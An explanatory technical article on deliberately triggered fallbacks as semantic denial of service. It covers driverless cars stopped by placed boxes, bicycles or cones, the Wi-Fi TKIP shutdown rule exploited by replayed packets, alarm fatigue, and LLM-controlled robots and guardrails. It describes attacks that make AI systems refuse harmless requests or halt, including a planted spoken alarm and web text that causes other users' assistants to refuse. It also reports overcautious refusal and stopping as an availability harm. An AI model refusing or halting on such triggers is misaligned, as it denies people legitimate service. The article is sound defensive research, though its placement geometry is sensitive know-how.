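# Deliberately triggered fallbacks as denial of service against cautious AI systems

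## What a forced fallback is

Many automated systems take a conservative action, called a fallback, when they are unsure or detect danger. A driverless car might stop, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) might give no answer, a language model might refuse a request, or a robot might halt and ask a human what to do. A forced fallback is one that an adversary causes on purpose, usually to put the system out of service. The adversary doesn't need to break into the software or crash it, because creating doubt or danger in the right place triggers the fallback.

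Security researchers call the resulting loss of service semantic denial of service. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for driverless cars that give up a normal manoeuvre because of harmless objects near the road. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) uses it for robots controlled by a large language model (LLM). The attack is "semantic" because the machine keeps working but stops providing the service because of how it interprets its input, whereas an ordinary denial-of-service attack swamps the machine with traffic.

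### Why designers make caution the default

The preference for stopping is older than driverless cars. Since the 1970s, security engineers have taught that a protection mechanism should refuse by default and allow only what somebody has expressly permitted. The same preference applies when a system cannot complete a check. A fail-closed design then blocks the action, while a fail-open design lets it through. STIG Viewer (2015), a website that reproduces US military security requirements, lists one requiring a firewall or similar device to deny all traffic after it fails, because a device that fails open may let outside data in or protected data out. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, treats failing open as a defect in itself.

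Driverless cars have their own fallback, called the minimal risk condition. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, trace it to SAE J3016, the industry standard on driving automation. A car that cannot operate safely within the conditions it was designed for should slow down, pull over, stop and switch on its hazard lights. The reasoning is that a car has fewer ways to hit anything when it moves less, so if bad weather degrades a sensor, the car should stop and wait until the problem passes. *Automated vehicles* (2026) sorts the events that trigger this manoeuvre into faults, the limits of the design conditions, and unexpected reasons. An adversary can cause events in all three groups.

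Wan and colleagues expect companies to make their driving software as cautious as they can for commercial reasons too, because one fatal crash, whoever is to blame, can ruin a company's reputation and bring lawsuits or a halt to its business. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they tested open-source driving systems and not the companies' own code. The videos they collected of cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stuck with nothing in their way are consistent with it.

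Defaulting to caution makes sense if needless fallbacks do little harm and happen by accident. The first condition is doubtful even without an adversary. Tandon and colleagues list a driverless car that reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, in 2026 and blocked an ambulance, and according to *Automated vehicles*, engineers do not usually regard a stop in a motorway lane as safe. The second condition matters more here. As long as needless stops happen at random, engineers can count them in testing, estimate the average harm, and accept some rate of them in exchange for fewer crashes. That calculation no longer holds when someone triggers the stops deliberately.

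### Deceptive triggers and real hazards

The trigger is the object, signal, input or text that causes the fallback. A deceptive trigger makes the system respond to a danger that does not exist. Steinberg and Gal imagine an attacker who hides a five-dollar Bluetooth speaker behind a warehouse shelf. The speaker falsely announces "thermal runaway" (uncontrolled overheating) in a robot's motor, the robot's software transcribes the words, and the robot halts. An attacker could also cause the halt by creating a real danger, for example by setting fire to the shelf.

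Deception produces a false fallback, which is a fallback that a system takes when carrying on as normal would have been safe. Wan and colleagues write down the rule that such a stop breaks:

$$\text{IsSafeToDrive} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{Stop}$$

The formula means that if it is safe to drive, the car does not stop. A false fallback is any case where the car stops even though it is safe to drive. The researchers acknowledge that this is harder to apply than it looks. A collision is easy to recognise, but there is no clear boundary between a road on which it is safe to proceed and one on which it is not. They therefore considered only situations that ordinary driving norms settle, such as those where objects lie wholly off the road.

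The word "false" describes the situation, not the quality of the system's reasoning. Steinberg and Gal insist that the model in the warehouse example made no error, because it responded to an alarm as its makers had trained it to. A shout from a worker with a hand in the machine would reach the model as the same kind of text. Steinberg and Gal tried seven sets of written instructions on four models, and every set that reduced the attack's success also weakened the response to real hazards.

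The remedies that can work also depend on whether the trigger is deceptive or a real hazard. Better information can, at least in principle, expose a deceptive trigger. It does not help against a real hazard, because the system is right to stop. The defender can then only remove the hazard, deter the person who created it, or shorten the time until normal operation resumes.

### Evasion, exhaustion, obstruction and plain overcaution

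The adversary attacks availability, the property that a system does its job when someone calls on it. The loss can be temporary. The US standards agency NIST, in its definition of *denial of service (DoS)*, includes delaying time-critical operations, where the critical time may be milliseconds or hours depending on the service. A robotaxi that stands still for ten minutes and then drives on has therefore lost availability in the ordinary technical sense. So has a language model that turns away harmless requests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails (separate filters that check a language model's inputs and outputs), calls its figures for harmless requests "an availability number, not a usability footnote".

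Most security research on AI concerns evasion, in which an adversary makes a system miss a real danger, as when a jailbreak gets a harmful request past a language model's safeguards. A deceptive forced fallback does the reverse by making a system stop when it does not need to. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) presents an attack of this kind, which alters harmless pictures until a guardrail blocks them, and calls the result logical denial of service. A defender who makes a given detector more sensitive in order to counter evasion will, other things being equal, make deceptive forced fallbacks easier to cause.

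Most people associate "denial of service" with resource exhaustion. One of the definitions in NIST's *availability* mentions flooding network bandwidth and consuming memory or processor cycles. A semantic attack instead exhausts the robot's "willingness to continue acting", as Steinberg and Gal put it. Whether extra capacity would help is a fair test of which attack has occurred. Ten times the bandwidth may be enough to withstand a flood, but it won't move a car that has stopped because of a cardboard box.

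Some attacks begin as resource exhaustion and then force a fallback. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact* (2026) examines a flood on the radio link through which connected cars receive the timing of traffic lights. At high adoption of the technology, the flood exhausts the link and the delivery rate of those messages falls to roughly 0.2. The study then considers two fail-safe responses, in which the cars either return to conventional adaptive cruise control or make a controlled stop. The controlled stop is a forced fallback triggered by the flood. Other attacks paralyze a system without involving its caution. Steinberg and Gal compare their own attack with FreezeVLA, which alters a robot's camera images until its model emits the marker that ends its output. The robot freezes, but not because anything looked dangerous, so this is not a fallback in the sense defined above.

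Physical obstruction is harder to separate from a forced fallback. A lorry parked across the whole road stops every driver, cautious or not. Wan and colleagues exclude obstacles directly ahead of the car from their study because stopping for them reveals no flaw in the planning software. A usable test is whether the vehicle could proceed if it were less cautious, which it could not do behind the lorry.

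Real incidents can mix the two. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who pulls his Toyota in front of Waymo cars and then sets traffic cones around them. The Toyota would hold up a human driver too, but the cones would barely delay someone who could get out and move them. They stop the Waymo because its software treats them as marking a no-go zone.

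Overcaution with no adversary looks the same from the outside as a forced false fallback. Wan and colleagues report that traffic cones that were not blocking the road kept a Waymo car stuck for more than ten minutes. The car twice requested help from remote operators, which made matters worse, and a road crew eventually had to come out. Tandon and colleagues describe how around ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach district in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. Neither account mentions anyone who wanted the cars to stop.

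These stops differ from forced ones only in intent, which can't be read from a car's sensor data. A box that fell off a van looks the same as one that somebody planted, so an operator who counts only proven attacks will probably count too few. Intent can also be ambiguous. According to Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back*, residents of a dead-end street put out a child's plastic traffic sign to keep empty Waymo cars away, and eight cars got stuck trying to turn around. This case is at the very edge of the definition because the residents acted on purpose but wanted to keep the cars out, not trap them.

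### Three invented cases

Suppose a person steps in front of a driverless car and stays there to keep it from leaving. The car is right to stop, since driving on would injure someone, and it would still be right to stop if it knew the person's motives. The stop is forced because the person is standing there to cause it. If the same person were merely slow to cross, the stop would be just as correct but not forced. This is a forced fallback through a real hazard. Unlike in the case of the parked lorry, the car could physically proceed, and only its caution prevents it.

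Something close to the invented case happened in San Francisco's Marina District in 2025. Wang (2025), in *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco*, reports that a crowd blocked a Waymo car and men climbed on top of it. At one point, three of the cars were stalled. The car drove on after police officers cleared the people away, and better sensors would not have freed it sooner.

Next, suppose that the car stops for a harmless cardboard box lying beside the lane and clear of it. This fallback is false, because the car could have driven past. It is also forced if somebody put the box there to stop the car, and accidental if the wind blew it there. A better-informed system would drive on, where "better-informed" includes judging correctly whether the box matters. The car's sensors may have reported the box's position correctly, while a planning rule with too wide a safety margin treated the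 empty lane as blocked. More accurate sensing would not fix that error.

The covered camera is harder to classify. Suppose somebody tapes over a car's main camera and the car stops on a road that happens to be empty. The stop is correct as well as forced, even though there was nothing to hit. Under the definition, a stop is mistaken only if carrying on as normal would have been safe, and a car that cannot see is unsafe on any road where something might appear. The adversary has made the car itself a real hazard, and stopping is what the minimal risk condition prescribes for a degraded sensor. Tangermann mentions protesters who have immobilised Waymo cars in a similar way, by obstructing the cameras with cones.

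Whether a better-informed car would still stop with its camera covered depends on what the extra information is. Knowing who taped over the lens, and why, would not change the decision to stop. But if another camera or a laser scanner gave the car a good enough view of the road to drive by, it could safely continue, and stopping would then be a false fallback.

### What changes when someone chooses the moment

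None of the behaviour in these cases requires an adversary. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the needless stops they found can also arise naturally, and that safety engineers would study them anyway. They argue that the stops are a security problem because an adversary can trigger them more often and in a controlled and strategic way, for example by forcing an emergency stop on a motorway ramp or blocking the road outside a police or fire station.

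An accidental stop happens wherever the car is at the time, usually somewhere unimportant. An adversary can wait for the place and time at which a stop would do the most harm. They can also repeat a trigger that has worked, and it may well work on every car that runs the same software. The average harm from past accidental stops is therefore a poor guide to the harm from the next deliberate one.

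Fleet statistics can hide the problem for the same reason. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo has driven more than 270 million driverless miles and adds about four million each week, and that police link the Denver man to around 30 incidents since the company launched there in September. Even if every incident stopped a car, that would be less than one stop per million miles over those roughly twelve weeks. An engineer who looked only at the national rate could reasonably ignore the problem, even though the incidents all took place in one city, at times that one man picked.

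## The cost of a false fallback and the adversary's leverage

An adversary's gain from triggering stops depends on how much each stop harms the operator, how much effort it takes to cause one, and how much evidence the system needs before it stops. Many systems need very little. A count of stops per million miles doesn't measure the harm to the operator or the adversary's effort.

### When it is right to stop

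Suppose that a system receives a signal of possible danger, and that the danger is real with probability $p$. If the system carries on and the danger is real, the harm is $H$. If it stops and there was no danger, the needless stop costs $C$. To keep things simple, correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for such choices, which is to pick the option with the lowest expected cost. Carrying on has an expected cost of $pH$ and stopping has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$, so stopping is right when

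$$pH > (1-p)C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

A large $H$ makes this threshold low. Suppose, for illustration, that ignoring a real danger causes a loss of 1,000,000 and a needless stop causes a loss of 100. The threshold is then 100/1,000,100, or about 1 in 10,000, so the system should stop even when it is 99.9% likely that nothing is wrong. A system that stops exactly at the threshold makes about 10,000 needless stops for every danger it avoids. It still breaks even, because the total loss from those stops equals the loss from the one accident.

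Weak evidence can be enough to reach such a threshold. Suppose a real danger is present at one moment in a million, and a certain sensor reading is 100 times more likely when there is a danger than when there isn't. That reading raises the probability of danger from one in a million to about one in 10,000, which is just high enough to make stopping worthwhile. An adversary can therefore trigger a stop with a poor imitation of a danger, as long as it produces the same reading.

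Designers may never calculate this threshold, but a planning rule with a wide safety margin or a filter with a low cut-off implies one. A low threshold minimises the expected loss as long as $p$ correctly reflects how often the signal accompanies a real danger. An adversary who manufactures the signal makes that estimate wrong.

### Leverage and lost time

Leverage is the defender's loss per trigger divided by the adversary's cost per trigger. The defender's loss depends on the cost per unit of time for each machine or user out of service ($c$), the recovery time from the fallback until normal operation resumes ($D$), and the number of machines or users affected ($N$). If each trigger costs the adversary $k$, then

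$$\text{leverage} = \frac{c \, D \, N}{k}.$$

The product $cDN$ is simply the cost $C$ of a needless stop, provided that the loss grows steadily with time.

Steinberg and Gal imagine a five-dollar speaker hidden behind a warehouse shelf. If one false announcement halts ten robots for half an hour, and an idle robot costs its owner 60 dollars an hour, the owner loses 300 dollars and the adversary's leverage is 60. A reusable trigger is much worse for the defender than its purchase price suggests. If the speaker makes 100 announcements before anyone finds it, each one costs the adversary five cents and the leverage is 6,000.

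The adversary must also spend time and risk punishment. For someone who stands in front of a driverless car in daylight, that risk may be the main drawback, since the car has cameras. A hidden speaker carries less risk.

An adversary can raise $c$ by choosing where and when to trigger the fallback. The defender usually has more control over $D$ and $N$. Restarting sooner reduces $D$, and keeping one machine's alarm from halting the others reduces $N$. But if a system has to wait for a person to release it, $D$ grows with that person's queue.

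Recovery time also limits how much service an adversary can take away. One trigger removes at most $D$. If triggers arrive at rate $r$, then a period of length $T$ contains $rT$ of them, and together they remove at most $rTD$. Dividing by $T$ gives the share of time lost, which of course cannot exceed 1:

$$\text{share of time lost} \le \min(1,\, rD).$$

With a recovery time of ten minutes, three triggers an hour can stop the system half the time, and six can stop it all the time. The formula gives an upper limit because a trigger that arrives while the system is stopped may add nothing. If six triggers an hour arrived at random moments, and those that arrived during a stop had no effect, the system would be down only half the time. An adversary who watches for the restart and triggers the next stop immediately causes twice as much downtime with the same number of triggers.

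### The Wi-Fi rule that shuts down the network

A published rule from an old Wi-Fi protocol gives values for these quantities. In 2002, engineers needed a replacement for WEP, the broken encryption scheme of early Wi-Fi, that would run on the millions of devices already in use. The replacement, the Temporal Key Integrity Protocol (TKIP), attaches a short code called Michael to each message so that the receiver can detect forgeries. The devices had so little computing power that Michael had to be weak, so the designers added a fallback to compensate.

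According to Vanhoef and Piessens (2013, *Practical Verification of WPA-TKIP Vulnerabilities*), an access point that detects two invalid codes within a minute must disconnect every TKIP client and then stop sending and receiving TKIP traffic for one minute. After the first failure, the access point only discards the bad message and starts a timer, according to a working document from IEEE (2003), the engineering body that publishes the standard.

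The pause slows down guessing. Ferguson (2002), in *Michael*, the design document for the code, calculates that a forger limited to one attempt a minute would need about a year to succeed if the code has 20 bits of strength. The pause also seemed to cause almost no disruption. Earlier checks filter out nearly all messages damaged by radio noise, so Ferguson put the rate of accidental alarms at one every 50 days in the very worst conditions. That is a good argument for a low threshold, but the figure doesn't include alarms that an attacker triggers deliberately.

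Ferguson conceded that an attacker could take down the network under the proposed rule with one forged packet a minute. Random data would not set off an alarm, because the receiver silently drops packets that are out of sequence or fail an earlier checksum. Ferguson thought an attacker would have to intercept a genuine packet, jam its reception, alter it and send it on, and hoped that most hardware would not allow this.

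Eleven years later, Vanhoef and Piessens described a much easier way to trigger the shutdown. Newer Wi-Fi equipment sorts traffic into priority channels, each with its own sequence counter. The attacker records an encrypted packet from one channel and replays it on another channel whose counter is lower. The receiver accepts the packet as new and decrypts it correctly. But the Michael code also covers the priority, which has changed, so the final check fails. Replaying the packet a second time shuts the network down, and the attacker never needs the password. The attack worked on every device they tested because all of them followed the standard's rule correctly. The rule and the recovery time had not changed, but the attack now took much less effort than the designer had estimated.

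Two packets a minute make one trigger a minute, and recovery takes one minute, so $rD = 1$ and the network can be down all the time. In practice it is down very slightly less, because clients have to reconnect and send something new for the attacker to record. Each packet removes 30 seconds of service from everyone connected. If a packet takes two milliseconds to send, the attacker transmits for four milliseconds to silence the network for 60 seconds, which is a leverage of 15,000 as a ratio of times. With 20 clients, the leverage is 300,000 in client-seconds. By the same measure, a crude jammer that has to transmit continuously has a leverage of 1 for each client.

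The alarm correctly indicates an attacker, but the fallback is still false. Someone who replays packets to cause a shutdown is not guessing codes, so the access point could have safely kept running, but it cannot distinguish the two attacks. NIST's *Establishing Wireless Robust Security Networks* acknowledges the replay attack in a footnote, which describes TKIP as preserving integrity "at the expense of availability".

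Ferguson argued that the rule added very little to what an attacker could already do. Wi-Fi was already open to jamming, and an attacker could also take down a network with about ten very short bursts a second, aimed at the signal by which an access point announces itself. Ferguson added that forged packets leave log entries and start a hunt for the culprit, whereas some other attacks just make the network seem unreliable. His argument is fair, and it means that the defender should compare a new attack's leverage with that of the easiest existing one. But ten bursts a second is 600 a minute, whereas two packets were enough to trigger the shutdown rule. Vanhoef and Piessens also point out that other attacks known by 2013 could halt traffic for a minute with few packets, but did not disconnect all the clients at once. The shutdown rule did, so $N$ was the whole network.

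### A ceiling on the loss

A defender does not have to go on responding forever. At some point it becomes cheaper to ignore the signal and accept the occasional disaster. Suppose that real dangers occur at rate $q$ and false triggers at rate $a$, and that the defender cannot tell them apart. Responding to everything costs $aC$ per day in needless stops. Ignoring everything costs $qH$ per day in harm. Ignoring a fraction of the signals costs something in between, so the defender does best at one end or the other and loses

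$$\min(aC,\; qH).$$

If $H$ stays at 1,000,000 and $C$ at 100, and a real danger occurs once in 100 days ($q = 0.01$), ignoring the signal costs 10,000 a day, however many false triggers there are. Responding costs the same when $a$ reaches 100.

| False triggers per day | Share of signals that are real | Daily loss if the defender responds | Daily loss if the defender ignores the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
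| 0.01 | 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 | about 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | about 0.01% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.001% | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The switch happens at 100 false triggers a day because the probability that a signal is real has then fallen to the stopping threshold, $C/(C+H)$. With 100 false signals and 0.01 real ones a day, that probability is about 1 in 10,000.

The result assumes that the defender knows both rates, that every needless stop costs the same, and that a correct stop costs nothing. It also assumes that the defender can ignore the signal, which is often untrue. A robotaxi company cannot decide to drive through people who step into the road, however many of them are pranksters, so its loss keeps rising with $a$ until service stops completely. If a day's complete standstill costs 5,000, false triggers never cost more than 5,000 a day and ignoring the signal never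 reduces the loss. A defender who can recognise some false triggers, for instance by checking a second sensor, loses less than the formula predicts, since only the unrecognised ones count towards $a$.

People argued about the Wi-Fi rule in similar terms. In *DOS attack on WPA 802.11?*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, Reinhold (2002) considered a business that sells wireless access to the public. A successful forgery might merely let someone use the network for free, while a shutdown could do much more damage to the business's revenue and reputation. Then $C$ is larger than $H$ and the threshold is above one half, so the network should shut down only if real forgery is more likely than not. Reinhold proposed letting each owner adjust the length of the shutdown or turn it off.

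Ferguson rejected the off switch in the same thread. With the best attack then known, a forger who could send 1,000 packets a second would expect to succeed within a week, and owners who already misconfigured their networks would misuse the option. Letting owners choose the threshold would help the hotspot owner, for whom a universal rule is wrong, but owners who don't understand the setting would get it wrong. Ferguson also argued that removing the shutdown would have no benefit, given the other ways to disrupt Wi-Fi. If so, the formula above is too optimistic, because it assumes that service returns once the defender ignores the signal. If the adversary switches to another attack, the defender accepts the harm $qH$ and still loses the service.

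### Adversaries who want the alarm ignored

The ceiling helps the defender against a vandal, because extra triggers beyond it do no further damage. A burglar, who wants a real danger to go unanswered, gains little from the false alarms themselves but a great deal once the defender stops responding to them.

The idea is much older than machine learning. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) repeats advice known in security circles since at least 1948, that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during a site's normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and likely to be lax. An intruder who can cause false alarms can also try to make staff lax at other times.

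Axelsson writes about software that watches a computer network for break-ins, and his arithmetic shows that even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. He imagines a small installation with 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. If the software catches both and gives a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless events, there is about one false alarm a day, and about 66% of alarms are real. If the false alarm rate is one in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson expects that by then nobody will care when the alarm goes off. His calculation doesn't include an adversary, but one who could make harmless events look like intrusions would need to cause only about 99 extra false alarms a day to move the installation from the first case to the second.

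People also start ignoring alarms much earlier than the stopping threshold would justify. Axelsson cites studies of control rooms in power stations, paper mills, large ships and similar places, which seem to indicate that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false. In the illustration above, that happens with one false trigger every 100 days. An operator who ignored the alarm from then on would be accepting 10,000 a day in harm to save 1 a day in needless stops. The comparison is somewhat artificial, since nobody would notice a pattern in alarms that rare, and Axelsson notes that no such experiments had been done on intrusion detection. But it suggests that an adversary needs far fewer false triggers to make a person ignore an alarm than to make a perfectly calculating defender ignore it.

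*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the dilemma that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. As a compromise, it proposes acting on only some signals, using what it calls waiting-time policies. The Wi-Fi rule already included a simple form of waiting, since it allowed one failure and triggered a shutdown only after a second within the minute. This filters out accidents well, because two rare failures will hardly ever fall in the same minute, but an adversary could still force a shutdown by sending two packets instead of one.

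The ceiling may also be too low when an adversary wants the alarm ignored, because the rate of real dangers was measured while the alarm was working, and the alarm may have kept that rate low. Suppose that ignoring the alarm attracts one extra break-in every ten days. Then $q$ rises from 0.01 to 0.11 a day, and the cost of ignoring the alarm rises from 10,000 to 110,000 a day. The defender should therefore keep responding until false triggers reach 1,100 a day. A defender who uses the old rate will stop too soon.

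Reinhold predicted something similar for Wi-Fi. A few people driving around looking for open networks could send bad packets to every protected one, the administrators would turn off the new protection, and others would never turn it on. This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. In 2013, Vanhoef and Piessens surveyed two Belgian municipalities and found that 71% of the encrypted networks still supported TKIP. Schepers, Ranganathan and Vanhoef, in *Practical Side-Channel Attacks against WPA-TKIP*, later found support on 44.81% of the protected networks in their own survey. Neither figure measures how many administrators had abandoned the protocol after an attack, and most access points offered no way to turn off the shutdown rule alone. The most likely explanation may be that few people carried out the attack because, although it took little effort, few wanted the result.

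### Who pays for the stop

Leverage matters only if the loss falls on somebody other than the adversary. A person who types something that makes a language model refuse to answer loses their own answer and gains nothing, and the operator loses very little. If they put the same text on a web page that other people's assistants will read, those assistants refuse to answer other people. Only the second case is a useful attack, although the trigger and the fallback are the same in both.

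Locking an account after several wrong passwords is meant to penalize whoever is guessing, but anyone who knows the username can enter wrong passwords and lock out the owner. Confining a fallback to the person who triggered it likewise requires a reliable way to identify that person.

Wi-Fi had no such way, since an attacker can copy another device's address. Even so, the rule could have paused only the client whose address appeared on the bad packets, leaving everyone else connected. But a separate limit for each client would have given a forger more guesses. On a network with 20 clients, the forger could have made 20 attempts a minute instead of one, cutting Ferguson's expected year to about 18 days. Sharing the limit across the network kept the forger slow but let one attacker disconnect everybody.

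Some of the people disconnected weren't using TKIP, the weak protocol. The standard requires the access point to suspend only TKIP traffic, but most of the access points that Vanhoef and Piessens tested also suspended traffic protected by CCMP, the stronger replacement, when a network allowed both. With those access points, a single old device that still used TKIP could expose every modern device on the network to disconnection.

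Shared costs also distort the defender's choice of threshold. When a robotaxi stops in traffic, the company loses a fare and some staff time, while the drivers behind it, who may include an ambulance crew, lose time. Suppose a needless stop costs the company 100 and everyone else 900, and the company would bear the full 1,000,000 if the car hit someone. The company will want the car to stop whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Counting everyone's losses, the right threshold is about 1 in 1,000. The car will therefore stop on weaker evidence than it should, and the company has little reason to pay for a faster restart when nine-tenths of the benefit would go to other people.

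## Objects placed to immobilise driverless vehicles

An ordinary object in the right place can stop a driverless car. Wan and colleagues showed this in simulation in 2022, using cardboard boxes and parked bicycles beside the road. In 2023, activists in San Francisco used traffic cones to stop real robotaxis.

### How a planner decides that a lane is blocked

Driverless cars usually plan in three layers. Route planning picks the roads, behavioural planning makes decisions such as cruising, stopping or changing lane, and local planning turns each decision into an exact path. Wan and colleagues studied behavioural planning in two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. Both systems use rules written by hand for this layer.

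When following a lane, Apollo 5.0 checks whether the car fits. It starts with the lane edges as the limits of the drivable space, then checks each stationary object the sensors have detected. For an object on the left, it adds a 0.4 m safety buffer to the side nearest the lane. If this buffered edge lies inside the current left limit, it becomes the new limit. Apollo handles objects on the right the same way. If the remaining space is narrower than the car, whose width is set to 2.11 m in the program, Apollo marks the lane as blocked.

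The narrowest urban lanes are 2.7 m wide. With a box just outside each edge of such a lane, the remaining width is

$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9 \text{ m},$$

which is less than 2.11 m. On a single-lane road the car has nowhere else to go, so it stops permanently in front of an empty lane.

One box would leave 2.3 m, which is enough to drive through. The gap between two boxes has to be under 2.91 m (the car's width plus both buffers), so in a 3 m lane both would have to stand in the lane. They don't have to be level with each other. In the newest version examined, they could be up to 5 m apart along the road, which makes them look less like a trap.

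Autoware is easier to stop because it keeps 1.2 m between the car and any obstacle. Two boxes can block a road up to 4.35 m wide. If the lane is 2.7 m wide, each box can stand more than 80 cm back from the lane's edge.

A buffer is reasonable, because a car 2.11 m wide in the middle of a 2.7 m lane has only about 30 cm on each side. If there were boxes at both edges of the lane, a careful driver would slow down and go through, whereas Apollo treats a lane without its full buffer as impassable.

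### The planning invariant

To find such flaws automatically, a testing program needs a rule for when a stop is excessive. Wan and colleagues call their rule a planning invariant. It specifies a driving situation, conditions on nearby objects, and the behaviour the planner should maintain as long as every object meets its conditions. The researchers took the conditions from common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook.

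Let $O$ be the set of objects around the car, and let $C(x)$ mean that object $x$ meets the conditions for its type. For following a lane, the invariant is

$$\big(\forall x \in O:\ C(x)\big) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{Stop}.$$

The planner fails the test if the car stops when every object meets its conditions. For a stationary object, every corner of its outline must lie outside the lane. Another vehicle must either follow the car at a safe distance, and no faster than the car, or keep to a different lane. A pedestrian must be off the road and not walking towards it.

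A computer can check these conditions because they are geometric, but the test can't identify overcaution towards a box that sticks slightly into the lane or a pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb. It also relies on the norms being right about safety. A box beside the road could hide a child, for instance, so slowing down for it would be good driving even though the box breaks no norm.

### How PlanFuzz searches for violations

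The researchers' testing program, PlanFuzz, uses fuzzing, which means running software on many automatically varied inputs until it misbehaves. The starting cases came from 40 simulated drives, five in each of eight situations, including following a lane, changing lane, crossing a junction and parking. From each starting case, PlanFuzz works as follows:

1. It adds objects of random type, size and position.
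2. It moves any object that breaks the invariant's conditions to a place where it meets them.
3. It runs the planner and measures how close the planner came to a decision that violates the invariant.
4. It keeps the closest cases, varies and recombines them, and repeats the process until it finds a violation or 100 rounds bring no improvement.

The third step is the difficult one, because a planner's output of "go" or "stop" doesn't show whether moving a box has brought the car closer to stopping. PlanFuzz therefore examines the numerical comparisons inside the program that lead to the decision. In the 2.7 m lane, the drivable width exceeds the car's width by 59 cm with no boxes and by 19 cm with one box at the edge. The car keeps driving in both cases, but the shrinking difference shows that the search is getting closer to making it stop.

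Wan and colleagues tested three planners: Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware. They report 11,912 starting cases in their introduction but 28,789 in their evaluation section. They found nine vulnerabilities. Seven can cause a permanent stop, one can keep a car from ever making a lane change it needs to reach its destination, and one causes an emergency stop. The researchers checked all nine by hand and found no false positives.

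| Planner | Situation | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lane | Vehicle following close behind | No lane change |
| Apollo | Passing a vehicle that blocks the lane | Second object in front of that vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a vehicle that blocks the lane | Boxes off the road | Permanent stop |
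| Apollo | Junction with traffic lights | Pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Junction with traffic lights | Pedestrian walking away from the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Junction with a stop sign | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

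At a four-way stop, Apollo lets vehicles and bicycles that arrived earlier go first. It looks for them up to 5 m from a lane, although even a motorway lane is only about 3.6 m wide, so it includes bicycles parked off the road. An attacker can exploit this by parking two bicycles there, which is enough to defeat the program's time limits and make the car wait forever for them to leave.

Starting from cases known to lead to a vulnerability, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each of the nine vulnerabilities. An off-the-shelf fuzzer that lacked PlanFuzz's invariant and distance measure found none of them in 24 hours.

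### Limits of the demonstration and the cost of a fix

The researchers staged three of the attacks in a simulator, running the complete driving system more than ten times for each. In the Autoware test, the car stopped about 10 m before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. An inspection of the code confirmed that the car would have stayed there permanently.

The researchers also set a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside a marked lane in a car park. For safety, a person drove the test car between the objects while its laser scanner recorded the scene. When the researchers ran Autoware on the recording, it detected both objects correctly and returned a stop decision in every frame. Data from a real sensor can therefore cause the planner to stop, but the software never controlled the car.

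PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, so outsiders can't run it on the software of companies such as Waymo, and Apollo's flaws may not exist in that software. However, Wan and colleagues suspected that a planning fault had caused a Waymo car to get stuck among harmless cones, because the display inside the car showed its surroundings correctly. Waymo had published no official explanation. Once somebody has described a flaw, the need for source code protects an operator less, because an attacker can then exploit the flaw with only the boxes.

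One of the nine flaws is probably a programming error, in which Apollo carries a value over from one object to the next, and a patch could correct it. The other eight come from overcautious settings or rules, and loosening those could cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest a buffer that shrinks as the car slows down, or a detector for suspicious arrangements of objects, but built neither. They confirmed that all seven Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, then the latest, and they report no fix by the developers.

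### Later tests, including learned planners

*Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the next version, Apollo 7.0, without using its source code. Its program, TrashFuzz, arranges bins, benches, trees and hydrants beside a simulated road. Each arrangement must follow 12 placement rules drawn from Singapore's public guidelines and waste companies' instructions. The arrangements led Apollo to break 15 of 24 traffic laws, mostly by hesitating or failing to proceed.

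These failures began in perception, the part of the software that identifies objects. Apollo sometimes mistook a bin for a pedestrian and waited for it to move. In other tests, a few objects overloaded the component that reads traffic lights, and the car treated the light as permanently red or yellow. PlanFuzz had given the planners correct descriptions of every object, so the two studies found different faults, and correcting one kind would leave the other. The results for version 7.0 therefore don't show whether Baidu had repaired the planning rules. The objects also didn't cause every violation. Sun and colleagues split the laws into 82 possible kinds of violation, and Apollo committed seven on average with no added objects and about 20 with seven objects.

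Learned planners train on driving data instead of following handwritten rules. In 2022, Wan and colleagues could still dismiss them as experimental, but *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) names eleven driving systems in which a trained model proposes or chooses the car's path. No line of code in such a planner sets a 0.4 m buffer, so a developer can't simply look up how cautious it is.

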